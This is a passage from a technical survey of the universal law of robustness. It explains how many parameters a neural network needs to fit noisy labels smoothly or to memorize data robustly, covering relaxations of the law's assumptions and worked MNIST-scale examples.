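points, so log N is at most p·log(48WJ/γ). Substituting this for log N gives the law, with p under the square root and a logarithmic factor beside it. The grid includes only functions that are themselves smooth enough, so isoperimetry applies to each of them.

Because of the logarithm, the exact limits on the parameters have little effect on the result. When γ = 1 and WJ is ten million, each parameter contributes about 20 to log N. Making WJ 100,000 times larger raises that to only about 31.5. But if the weights can be arbitrarily large, this argument doesn't provide a finite grid.

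Depth affects the bound through J. In a network with D layers, each later layer can magnify a change in an early weight, so J can grow exponentially with D, and log J can grow linearly. This may reduce the lower bound on L by a factor of about √D.

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, gives a bound of order √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p).

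### Why the noise matters

Real labels are rarely pure coin flips. Write each label as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label for the input x and z is the noise. For a function f, the squared error at one point is

(f − y)² = (f − g)² − 2z(f − g) + z².

Now average over the training points. The average of z² is close to σ², and the average of (f − g)² cannot be negative. If the average of (f − y)² is at most σ² − γ, it follows that

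average of z(f − g) ≥ γ/2,

apart from a small sampling error. So f must deviate from the true rule in the same direction as the noise, on average. No other way of fitting the true rule can bring the training error below σ².

The labeller from the earlier example errs one time in ten. On images whose correct label is +1, g is therefore 0.8, and the noise z is 0.2 when the labeller is right and −1.8 when they are wrong. The average of z² is σ² = 0.36. A function f that reproduces every label has f − g = z, so the average of z(f − g) is also 0.36.

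A single smooth function f chosen in advance falls far short of that. The true rule g and the average of f are both fixed before the labels are drawn, so their products with the noise average to almost zero. That leaves the product of the noise with the fluctuation of f around its average. By isoperimetry, this fluctuation is typically about L/√d, and averaging over n independent points reduces the product to about L/√(nd). For L = 1, n = 60,000 and d = 784, this is about 0.00015, more than 2,000 times smaller than 0.36.

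Searching N functions raises the largest value found by a factor of about √(log N), which is about √p for a family with p parameters. That value can therefore reach γ only if L·√(p/(nd)) is at least of order γ, which is the universal law rearranged.

The law applies only to models that memorise noise, which need many parameters to be robust. Suppose the true rule is smooth and a small network can represent it. That network has a training error of about σ², so the law does not apply, and the network may be both small and smooth. With perfectly clean labels, σ² is zero and the law gives no bound.

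### A lookup table that matches the bound

The order nd is also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at every training point:

f(x) = the sum over all training points i of yᵢ·max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖)

Each bump has height 1 at its own training point and falls to zero at a distance of 1/2. If the training points are at least 1 apart, the bumps do not overlap, f equals the label at every training point, and L is 2. The function is a lookup table that stores the d coordinates and the label of each of the n points, so it has n(d + 1) parameters. According to the law, no other family of functions with bounded parameters can fit noisy labels equally smoothly with far fewer parameters.

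A less smooth fit can use a smaller table that keeps only m of the d dimensions, for instance the first m coordinates if the inputs are Gaussian. Typical distances between points shrink by a factor of √(m/d), so the bumps must be narrower by the same factor, and their slopes rise by √(d/m). The table now has p = n(m + 1) parameters, or about nm, so m is about p/n and the slopes rise by about √(nd/p), the same expression as in the lower bound. Varying m covers the whole trade-off between size and smoothness.

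For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, the full table has 47.1 million parameters. Keeping 196 coordinates per point reduces this to 11.8 million and roughly doubles L. The method fails when m is not much larger than log n, because some points then end up very close together. A table with 470,000 parameters could keep only about seven coordinates per point, which is too few, so logarithmic factors matter in that range.

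The lookup table shows that the law cannot be much stronger for families of functions in general. But the table is not an ordinary neural network, so a particular network design may need more parameters than the law requires.

### An example with 60,000 points

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 4.7 × 10⁷. The next table gives √(nd/p) for several model sizes p, leaving out constants and logarithms. It assumes coin-flip labels and an exact fit. The second column gives p/d, which is roughly the width of a two-layer network with p parameters.

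| Parameters (p) | Width of a two-layer network | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 77 | 28 |
| 470,400 | 600 | 10 |
| 4,704,000 | 6,000 | 3.2 |
| 47,040,000 | 60,000 | 1 |

With 4.7 × 10⁵ parameters, almost eight per training point, the model's Lipschitz constant L is at least about 10. With a constant that large, the model's answer is guaranteed to stay the same only within a distance of about 0.1 from an input, while typical inputs are 1.41 apart. The lower bound on L is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so halving it takes four times as many parameters. For the labeller who errs one time in ten, γ is at most 0.36, so the bound for this model falls from 10 to 3.6.

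These values of L are for inputs with a typical length of about 1. Multiplying all inputs by ten would divide L by ten without making the model more robust relative to the data. Real images may not behave like isoperimetric data with d = 784, since their pixels are far from independent.

The constants that the table leaves out are large. Peter's version of the law is

L ≥ (γ/512)·√(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is p·log(48WJ/γ) plus a small term for the probability of failure. With c = 1, γ = 1 and a logarithm of 20, the bound for the model with 470,400 parameters is about 0.004 instead of 10. This is useless, because two points with opposite labels at a distance of 1.41 already force L to be at least 1.41.

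Using a smaller model doesn't strengthen the bound much. Peter shows that fitting below the noise level at all requires Q to be larger than nγ²/1024. Substituting this into the bound caps it at √d/16 for any model that can fit the data, which is 1.75 when d is 784. Peter does not claim that these constants are the best possible, and the original constants are similar. The theorem establishes how L has to scale with n, d and p, but the 10 in the example is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a proven limit for a network of that size.

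### Sparse and distilled networks

Suppose that training can set any s of a network's p weights but must leave the rest at zero. There are at most p to the power s ways to choose the s weights, and each choice needs a grid for only s values, so the logarithm of the total number of grid points is of order s·log p instead of p. In Bubeck and Sellke's version of the law for sparse weights, s therefore replaces p, and p appears only inside a logarithm. For the data in the example, a network with 47 million weights of which 1% are non-zero has about the same bound as a dense network with 470,000 weights.

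The choice of which weights to keep when pruning a network can itself store information about the training data. *No Free Prune* (2024), by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, replaces p in the law with an "effective parameter count". This is the number of parameters left after pruning plus the mutual information between the data and the mask, the list of weights that pruning keeps. Mutual information measures how much information the mask contains about the data.

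A mask chosen before seeing the data contains no information about it. But one chosen using the data, which keeps 1% of a network's 47 million weights, can carry up to about 3.8 million bits, or eight bits per remaining weight. A subnetwork found by training the full network and then pruning it can therefore have an effective parameter count much larger than its number of weights. This may help explain why pruning after training finds better small networks than pruning at the start. The mask's contribution is limited, however, and the sparse version of the law already accounts for every possible mask.

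The law applies only to networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise level. A network can have high robust accuracy without fitting them that closely, so these results are consistent with the small robust MNIST networks that Ye and colleagues obtained by pruning.

Another way to obtain a small network is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher might have 47 million parameters and fit noisy labels smoothly. If a student with 470,000 parameters copies it closely enough to fit the same labels below the noise level, the bound of about 10 still applies to the student, however smooth the teacher is. The union bound covers every function the student can represent, so the result holds regardless of how its parameters were found, although the teacher may make training easier.

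The law does not apply if the student learns only the smooth, simple part of the teacher's function, because its error on the noisy labels is then about σ². Stopping training before the network memorises the noise has the same effect.

### A necessary condition

Having about nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure that training finds one. For example, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* that models with fixed random features remain non-robust at any size.

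The law also doesn't identify where a function is steep. *Paper Analysis* notes that many methods for proving robustness use only the slope near the data, which may be small even when L is large. *The Price of Robustness* avoids part of this problem by using class stability, the average distance to a change of class, instead of L. Under its own assumptions, it also finds that classifiers that fit noisy labels need on the order of nd parameters.

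Even a smooth fit may do badly on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust test error, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, examined the connection. They measured the worst squared error within a distance ρ of each input. On the training points, its average is at most

(√(ordinary training error) + Lρ)².

On new data the average is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise in labels it has not seen. If a function with L = 2 fits the labeller's data exactly and ρ is 0.1, its robust error is at most 0.04 on the training points but at least 0.36 on new ones. A smooth fit to noisy labels can therefore look almost perfectly robust on the training set, regardless of how robust it is elsewhere. The gap does not mean that the function classifies new inputs badly, because the true rule also has an error of 0.36 when the test labels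 are noisy.

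## Does the law survive when its assumptions are relaxed?

Image classifiers do not quite fit the conditions of the universal law. Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry, training usually minimises cross-entropy rather than squared error, and a classifier's output jumps between classes. Other theorems have relaxed these conditions separately. The law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, and versions of it hold for cross-entropy and for discontinuous classifiers. The factor d disappears for arbitrary input distributions, and no such law holds in general without noisy labels.

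### Parameters of unlimited size

The law needs some limit on the parameters because a single real number can hold unlimited information. Suppose a model has one parameter, a, which selects function number a from a list of smooth functions. If a can be arbitrarily large, the list can include a function for every possible labelling of the training data, so one parameter is enough for a smooth fit.

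Bubeck and Sellke turned this idea into a three-layer network. They divide the sphere into 2^d cells by the signs of the d coordinates. If n is at most 2^d/100, it is very likely that at least three quarters of the random training points are alone in their cells and not too close to a border. For every way of labelling the cells +1 or −1, there is a function that equals the label inside each cell and changes steadily near the borders, with a Lipschitz constant of at most about 100·d^1.5. The network contains a fixed group of neurons for each of these 2^(2^d) functions, and its only adjustable parameter selects which group is switched on.

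With d = 40, this works for up to 11 billion training points. If we ignore the law's logarithm and set p = 1, L should be about 660,000, but the network matches at least three quarters of the labels with L at most about 25,000. The theorem still holds because its logarithm grows with parameter size. Here the parameter can be as large as 2^(2^40), whose logarithm is larger than nd, so the full bound on L is below 1.

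No one could build this network, because it has a doubly exponential number of neurons and its activation function comes from a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold that proves such a function exists without giving a formula. Bubeck and Sellke left open whether three-layer ReLU networks can do the same. The limit on parameters matters little in practice, because a computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) networks with p weights. So log N is at most about 22p, which is close to the 20 per parameter in the earlier example.

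Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, made a stricter assumption about the weights. Their proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a family can match random ±1 labels, on average. They considered two-layer networks without biases, with k neurons, an output weight vector of length at most A, and a weight vector of length at most B for each neuron. Any such network that fits random labels closely satisfies

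L ≥ (c/(AB))·√(n/k),

where c is about 0.007. If A and B are constants, this is the conjectured bound, and the capacity it counts is the number of neurons. But smooth fits may use much larger weights. The smooth network from the previous section, with one neuron per training point, has n output weights of ±10, so its A is 10√n. For weights of that size, the bound is close to zero.

Husain and Balle also covered deeper networks. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most B, a network with D layers satisfies L ≥ c√n/(2B)^D. This bound shrinks exponentially with depth, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's shrinks only by a factor of about √D. Neither result shows that deeper networks are smoother, because a weaker lower bound may only reflect a weaker proof. A version for ℓ∞, the measure most attack experiments use, is lower by a factor of √(log 2d), or about 2.7 for d = 784.

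### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's original conjecture put no limit on the weights. In July 2026, Shmalo proved it up to one logarithmic factor for every continuous piecewise-linear activation. For a ReLU network with k neurons whose training error is at least γ below the noise level, the bound is

L ≥ c·γ·√(n / ((k+1)·log(C(k+1)nd/γ))),

where c and C are constants. The inputs are either Gaussian or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions.

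With unlimited weights, no finite grid can cover the parameters. Shmalo therefore covers the functions that the networks compute, and shows that large weights must either cancel completely or make the function steep. The first step is to rewrite the network as

f(x) = v·x + c₀ + α₁·ReLU(u₁·x − t₁) + … + αₖ·ReLU(uₖ·x − tₖ),

where every u has length 1. Each ReLU term is flat on one side of the hyperplane u·x = t and rises on the other, so the function has a kink along that hyperplane. Terms with the same hyperplane merge into one, and terms whose hyperplane misses the data region become part of v·x + c₀.

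Neuron j's hyperplane contains a point that lies on no other neuron's hyperplane, because two distinct hyperplanes overlap in at most a thin slice of either one. Near that point, every other term is linear, so crossing the hyperplane in the direction uⱼ changes the slope of f from some value β to β + αⱼ. Both slopes must lie between −L and L, so |αⱼ| is at most 2L. Shmalo calls this property rigidity.

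For example, two neurons with coefficients of +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 cancel exactly if they share a hyperplane, so they drop out when the terms merge. If their hyperplanes are parallel but slightly apart, the function has a slope of about 1,000,000 in the strip between them. A smooth function therefore has moderate coefficients after the rewriting, whatever the original weights were. A finite grid covers all such functions, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke.

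On a sphere, the limit is |αⱼ|·√(1 − tⱼ²) ≤ 2L. This limit fails on a circle, where each kink is only two points. Other lines can pass through those points, so the kinks can cancel, as they do in Shmalo's four-neuron example.

The proof depends only on the number of distinct kink hyperplanes, so redundant neurons don't lower the bound. For a convolutional layer, that number can be as large as the number of filters times the number of image positions, even though all positions share the same weights.

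Rigidity also fails for smooth activations, which have no kinks. If ψ is smooth, the two-neuron function

(ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x))/η

approaches the derivative of ψ as η shrinks. With η = 0.001 its output weights are ±1,000, and with η = 0.000001 they are ±1,000,000, but the function hardly changes and stays smooth. Large coefficients therefore no longer imply a steep function. For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proved L ≥ c√n for exact fits by networks with one neuron, without a logarithm, and matched the conjecture for two and three neurons under some conditions on n and d. The conjecture remains open for smooth activations at most larger widths. Whether the logarithm is necessary for ReLU is also unknown.

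Shmalo's experiments suggest that trained networks can be much steeper than the bound requires. Networks with 24, 96 and 384 neurons learned 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on large weights to encourage smoothness. Their steepest measured slopes were 5.52, 4.88 and 4.75, while √(n/k) was 2.83, 1.41 and 0.71. Using sixteen times as many neurons reduced the slope by only about 14%. If the inputs are well separated, a ReLU network with 2n neurons can be constructed to fit any labels with L below 5. It is still an open question whether narrower two-layer networks can get close to √(n/k).

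### Where the inputs come from

When the inputs come from a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, Bubeck and Sellke's law limits their number, r. The exact condition is

10⁴·r·log(8r/δ) ≤ nγ²,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ten distributions, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, n must be at least about 740,000, roughly twelve times the size of MNIST. These constants are probably far from the best possible, but a mixture with many components does require a lot of data.

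A weaker condition than isoperimetry is a Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a function to a constant times its average squared slope. Distributions with exponential tails can satisfy it even though they are less concentrated than Gaussian ones. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L is far from its average is then about exp(−√d/L) instead of exp(−d/L²). For n points the exponent becomes n√d/L, and the union bound requires p to be at least of that order. This gives

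L ≥ roughly n√d/p,

a bound that Bubeck and Sellke mention without working out the proof. A smooth fit now requires about n√d parameters instead of nd. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, that is 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang allow any distribution on a ball of radius 1. Without isoperimetry, they can use only the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most 2L across the ball. The exponent d/L² becomes 1/L², and their bound is L ≥ γ√(n/p), up to constants and logarithms. The bound holds for any norm, including ℓ∞.

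The factor d can disappear. Suppose that d = 10,000 and each input is one of the 10,000 coordinate vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are √2 apart. A lookup table with one adjustable value per vector has 10,000 parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. It fits almost all of 1,000 random inputs with coin-flip labels, missing only a few that repeat an input with the opposite label. The universal law would require a Lipschitz constant of order √(1,000 × 10,000/10,000), or about 32. These inputs violate isoperimetry, because a smooth function can take unrelated values at different coordinate vectors.

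Without the factor d, the bound is very weak. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so an exact fit to labels of both signs always has L ≥ 1. The bound √(n/p) exceeds 1 only if the model has fewer parameters than training points. The arbitrary-distribution bound therefore gives no reason to use more parameters than interpolation already needs.

Wu, Huang and Zhang present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for polynomially bounded weights, but their bound divides n by the number of parameters, p, while the conjecture divides it by the number of neurons, k. A two-layer network with d-dimensional inputs has about kd parameters, so their bound is √(n/(kd)), which is lower than the conjectured √(n/k) by a factor of √d.

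They also proved that for very large samples, no model can fit noisy labels smoothly, however many parameters it has:

L ≥ roughly γ·n^(1/d)

This happens because a ball in d dimensions can hold only a limited number of well-separated points, and noisy labels give some close neighbours opposite signs. In high dimensions, crowding the ball takes an enormous amount of data. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and it reaches 2 only when n is 2^784. In ten dimensions, 60,000 points already give a value of 3, although the constants in the theorem would make the bound much smaller.

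More and colleagues showed that the order n^(1/d) stays the same when the loss at each point is replaced by the worst loss within a fixed distance of it. They prove that the Rademacher complexity of these worst-case losses is at most twice that of the ordinary losses.

The large-sample result, which Wu, Huang and Zhang call a "curse of big data", applies only to models that memorise noise, and more data also makes the true rule easier to learn. Their final theorem shows that for some distributions, a learner restricted to smooth functions needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict new data well.

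### Cross-entropy and several outputs

Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem concerns a single output and squared error, though they also sketch an extension to other bounded Lipschitz losses. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended it to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy, and to networks with several outputs. For a convex function φ, the loss for predicting f when the label is y is

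D(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)·(y − f).

This is the gap at y between φ and its tangent line at f. With φ(t) = t², it equals (y − f)². With several outputs, the gradient of φ replaces φ′. Taking φ as the sum of t·log t over the class probabilities then gives cross-entropy.

For all these losses, the best possible prediction is the average label for the input, g(x) in the previous section. The average loss of this prediction is the noise level, which doesn't depend on the model. If a labeller errs one time in ten, the best prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and its average cross-entropy is 0.325. A network with a lower training loss has memorised some of the mistakes.

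The step that isolates the noise also carries over:

D(y, f) = D(g, f) + D(y, g) − (y − g)·(φ′(f) − φ′(g))

The first term cannot be negative and the second averages to the noise level, so only the last term can bring the training loss below it. For this to happen, φ′(f) must move in the same direction as the noise y − g. If φ′ is smooth, then φ′(f) is a smooth function of the input, and isoperimetry applies to it as before. For K outputs, the result is

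L ≥ roughly (γ/K)·√(nd/p),

with a constant that depends on φ. Here p is the number of parameters, and the factor d survives.

For cross-entropy, φ′ is a logarithm, whose slope grows without limit near zero. The theorem therefore requires both the true and the predicted probabilities to stay away from zero. If no predicted probability is below 0.01, the slope can be as large as 100, and the bound on L can be up to 100 times lower. Training to a very low cross-entropy pushes the probabilities of wrong classes towards zero, which weakens the bound further.

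The factor 1/K also weakens the bound. Since L depends on the square root of p, the bound now requires only nd/K² parameters for a smooth fit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 200,000 numbers per image, so nd/K² is about 0.2 parameters per image, far fewer than interpolation alone needs. The factor arises because the proof splits γ equally between the outputs and bounds each one separately. Shmalo's theorem for several outputs is weaker by the same factor for a similar reason. Neither result shows that classifiers with many classes are easier to make robust.

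### Classifiers whose answers jump

A classifier's final answer is a class, so it is discontinuous, and the Lipschitz constant of the scores behind it depends on their scale. *The Price of Robustness* avoids both problems by using class stability, the average distance from a random input x to the nearest input that the classifier f answers differently:

S(f) = E[ smallest ‖x − z‖ with f(z) ≠ f(x) ]

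The first theorem covers families with a finite number N of classifiers, and log N plays the role of p. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the family achieves. If a classifier's error rate on the training set is at least γ below R*, then with high probability its stability is at most of order

(1/γ)·√(p/(nd)),

or of order 1/√d, with a constant that depends on γ, if that is larger. The theorem requires isoperimetry and two mild geometric conditions on the inputs and the classes. Stability that does not shrink as d grows then requires about nd parameters, as in the original law. Without the geometric conditions, the bound on S is weaker and the requirement drops to about n√d.

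Low class stability means that typical inputs are close to a decision boundary, whereas a large L may come from one steep spot far from any data. With as many parameters as data points and d = 784, the average distance to the boundary would be of order 1/28, or about 0.036, for inputs of typical length 1, though constants could change this number considerably.

For infinite families, *The Price of Robustness* uses a different measure. If the classifier takes the sign of a score g, the distance from x to the nearest sign change is at least |g(x)|/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. The average of this guaranteed distance is called the "normalized co-stability", and its upper limit is of the same order as S, apart from a logarithm. But the true distance can be much larger, as in the earlier ramp example. Networks with limited-precision weights form a finite family, so the first theorem,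 which is about the true distance, can apply to them.

### Clean labels and early stopping

Without noise, a small smooth model may be correct. If all images are either clearly bright or clearly dark and are labeled accordingly, a two-parameter function of average brightness fits any number of them smoothly, so no lower bound on p can grow with n. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that some version of the law holds without noise, but they expect it would have to account for how training finds a function as well as which functions a model can represent.

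*The Price of Robustness* partly relaxes the noise condition. Its threshold R* can be positive because the labels are noisy or because the family contains no accurate classifier. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, R* is zero and there is again no bound.

The amount of noise affects how many parameters the law requires. When d is large enough relative to L²σ²/γ², Bubeck and Sellke's sharper version gives

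L ≥ roughly (γ/σ)·√(nd/p).

An exact fit has γ = σ², so γ/σ equals σ. For the labeller who errs one time in ten, σ is 0.6, so the bound for the model with 470,400 parameters rises from 3.6 in the simpler version to about 6.

Under the sharper version, a smooth exact fit requires about σ²nd parameters. This makes sense if a small smooth model can represent the true rule, because a lookup table then only has to store the mislabelled points. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. With two classes, σ² would then be about 0.13, so 60,000 points in 784 dimensions would require about 6 million parameters instead of 47 million.

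Stopping training when the error reaches σ² also avoids the law, because γ is then zero. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in support of this approach. More and colleagues call the underlying problem robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves robustness on the training set but reduces it on new data.

However, a network with a training error of σ² isn't necessarily smooth. It may have memorised part of the noise and missed part of the true rule, and these two effects can offset each other in the average error.

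### Other measures of smoothness

The trade-off between size and smoothness depends on how one measures smoothness. For two-layer networks, an alternative to L is the Barron norm. Leaving biases aside, it is the smallest possible value of

|a₁|·‖w₁‖ + … + |aₖ|·‖wₖ‖

over all ways of writing the function as a network, where a is a neuron's output weight and w its weight vector. Bubeck and Sellke cite a proof by Bubeck, Eldan, Lee and Mikulincer that a network can have close to the smallest possible size and the smallest possible Barron norm at the same time.

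Extra neurons don't help because the minimum norm needed to fit the labels does not depend on width. A single ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 correlates only weakly with n random labels. If we multiply its output by the label at each training point and add up the results, the total is at most of order √n. An exact fit needs a total of n, so the sum of |a|·‖w‖ over all neurons must be at least of order √n.

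Unlike the Barron norm, the Lipschitz constant L doesn't add up the slopes of neurons that are active in separate regions. In the smooth network with one neuron per training point, L is therefore at most 10, while the corresponding sum in the Barron norm is 10n. Widening a network can reduce L by using different neurons to fit different regions, but this doesn't reduce the Barron norm.

Average slope isn't a useful substitute for L either. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. For example, it can be flat almost everywhere, with a narrow bump at each training point.

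The table summarises the results, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the third column, p is the number of parameters and k the number of neurons.

| Change to the assumptions | Result | Capacity | Does the factor d survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (universal law) | L ≥ (γ/σ)√(nd/p) | p | Yes |
| Unlimited parameters, three layers with a special activation | One parameter can violate the law | p | No |
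| Unlimited weights, two layers, piecewise-linear activation | L ≥ γ√(n/k) | k | Yes, since p is about kd |
| Weight vectors of length at most A and B, two layers | L ≥ √(n/k)/(AB) | k | Yes, if A and B are constants |
| Poincaré inequality instead of isoperimetry | L ≥ n√d/p | p | Partly: a smooth fit needs n√d parameters |
| Any distribution on a ball | L ≥ γ√(n/p) | p | No |
| Any distribution and any model | L ≥ γn^(1/d) | None | No: the bound weakens as d grows |
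| Bregman loss with K outputs | L ≥ (γ/K)√(nd/p) | p | Yes |
| Discontinuous classifiers, finite family | S ≤ (1/γ)√(p/(nd)), or order 1/√d if larger | log N, in place of p | Yes |
| Clean labels, or training stopped at the noise level | No bound | – | – |
| Barron norm instead of L, two layers | No trade-off with size | k | – |

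## How large must a network be to classify whole neighbourhoods correctly?

A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that adversarial examples exist, so another group of theorems instead requires the network to give the correct label throughout a ball around each training point. These theorems do not assume noisy labels or isoperimetry. However, most of them concern the worst possible data set, so they limit network designs that must handle any data and may not apply to a network that only has to fit photographs.

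### Balls instead of slopes

Robust memorization means giving the correct label at every training point and throughout a ball around it. Its difficulty depends on how large the balls are compared with the gaps between classes. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure this with the robustness ratio:

ρ = radius of the balls / half the smallest distance D between two training points with different labels

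If the closest points with different labels are 1 apart and the balls have a radius of 0.25, ρ is 0.5. At ρ = 0 the task is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1 two balls with different labels touch, and no continuous function can give both labels at the point of contact. Multiplying all inputs by ten leaves ρ unchanged, and a network can undo the change by dividing its first-layer weights by ten.

A function that fits labels of ±1 with Lipschitz constant L has a guaranteed radius of 1/L, so its ratio is at least 2/(LD). With L = 10 and D = 1.41, this lower bound is 0.14.

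*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that classes in real data sets are usually much further apart than the attacker's budget, so the ratios that matter in practice are probably well below 1.

### Two balls can fix the labels of many points

The first capacity bound of this kind uses the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number m for which some set of m points can receive all 2^m possible labellings from the family. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can split three points in every possible way if the points are not in a row, but cannot do this for any set of four points.

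Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that any family that can robustly fit every labelling of any n points whose balls do not overlap has a VC dimension of at least order nd. For ordinary interpolation, a four-layer network with about n parameters is enough, and its VC dimension is at most order n·log n.

The factor d appears because two large balls can fix the labels of d other points. For example, suppose the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) need the labels +1, −1 and +1. We can place a training point labelled +1 at (1,−1,1) and one labelled −1 at (−1,1,−1). Each of the three points is then √2 from the training point that shares its label, so a continuous classifier that is correct throughout balls of radius √2 labels all three as required. Other labellings only need different signs in the training points'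 coordinates. In d dimensions, the same construction fixes d labels with two training points, and n/2 widely spaced pairs fix nd/2 labels.

The two training points in this example are 3.46 apart, so ρ is 1.41/1.73, or 0.82. In d dimensions, the construction needs ρ to be at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9994 for d = 784. The full factor d therefore appears only when the balls almost touch. For smaller ratios, Kim and colleagues proved that each pair can fix about 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. This is about five labels at ρ = 0.9 and one at ρ = 0.5, where the argument gives no stronger bound than ordinary memorization does.

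The number of parameters this requires depends on depth. A ReLU network with p parameters and H layers has a VC dimension of at most order pH·log p. If the number of layers is fixed, a VC dimension of nd therefore requires about nd parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. The universal law requires the same order for a smooth fit to noisy labels. If the network can be arbitrarily deep, its VC dimension can be as large as order p², and the requirement falls to about √(nd) parameters. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, that is about 6,900 parameters instead of 47 million.

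Such a small network would need extremely precise weights. If each of the p weights has 32 bits, a given design allows at most 2^(32p) different networks, so its VC dimension is at most 32p. When the balls almost touch, p must therefore be at least nd/64, or 735,000, at any depth. For ordinary memorization, the same argument gives a minimum of n/32, or 1,875.

This worst-case bound applies to a design that can handle every arrangement of n points, including pairs placed to fix as many labels as possible. A network that fits one particular data set can be much smaller.

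### How the parameter count grows with ρ

Without robustness, a network can memorize data with far fewer parameters than data points. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that about √n parameters are enough for any n points that satisfy a mild separation condition, up to logarithmic factors. If the network has at most H layers, the requirement rises to about n/H. These counts can be lower than the n parameters suggested by counting equations and unknowns because a single very precise weight can store many labels in its digits. For 60,000 random binary labels, √n is about 245, so each weight would have to hold about 245 bits. Vardi and colleagues also proved that any network with far fewer than n parameters needs such precision.

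Kim and colleagues found three ranges of ρ in which different numbers of parameters are enough for any data set. Leaving out logarithmic factors and about d weights that connect to the inputs, these are:

- about √n parameters for ρ up to 1/(5n√d);
- about n·d^(1/4)·√ρ for ρ between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), if tiny errors are acceptable;
- about n·d²·ρ⁴ for larger ρ.

In the lowest range, the network projects the data onto about log n dimensions and divides that space into a grid. Each ball is small enough to fit inside one cell, so the network only has to memorise a label for each cell number. The method of Vardi and colleagues does this with about √n parameters.

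In the middle range, some balls cross the borders between cells, so the construction divides the training points into groups and shifts the grid for each group in turn. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot switch cell numbers abruptly and makes errors in thin strips along the borders. The strips can be as thin as desired, so a random point in a ball is almost always classified correctly. But an attacker could look for a strip, so this result doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness. Allowing step functions as additional activations removes these errors without requiring a larger network.

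In the highest range, the network needs about ρ²d dimensions to keep the projected balls apart. The number of parameters grows with the square of this width, which explains the factor d²ρ⁴.

Kim and colleagues also proved a lower bound. A design that can robustly memorise every data set of n points needs, up to a constant,

p ≥ (ρ²·min(n, d) + 1)·d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)·√n.

The first term comes from the width of the first hidden layer and the second from the VC dimension. The width argument uses a dataset in which the origin has one label and the d unit vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, have the other. The smallest distance between the classes is 1, so the balls have radius ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons depends on only m weighted sums of the input, so its output is unaffected by changes within some subspace of at least d − m dimensions. At least one of the unit vectors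 lies within √(m/d) of this subspace. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), some point in that vector's ball and some point in the origin's ball produce identical first-layer outputs, so the network gives them the same label. To classify both balls correctly, m must therefore be at least ρ²d.

If robustness isn't required, a single neuron can separate these classes by checking whether the coordinates add up to more than 1/2. In 784 dimensions, this rule tolerates ratios ρ up to 1/√784, or about 0.036, which is exactly the limit for a first layer with one neuron (m = 1). For ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least 196 neurons.

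The requirement also applies beyond this specially constructed data set. Bubeck and colleagues' projection argument for two-layer networks implies a similar width, up to a constant, for random points with random labels when n is at least about d.

For n = 60,000, d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, the radius is a quarter of the smallest distance between classes. The first layer alone has at least 153,860 weights and biases (196 × 785). The VC term adds only about 280 (1.15 × 245). The construction that works for every data set has about 2.3 billion parameters (60,000 × 784² × 0.5⁴). The table repeats this calculation for other ratios, leaving out constants and logarithms in the last two columns.

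| ρ | Neurons required in the first layer | Parameters required | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 11,000 (with tiny errors) |
| 0.1 | 8 | 7,200 | 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | 196 | 155,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.9 | 636 | 500,000 | 24 billion |

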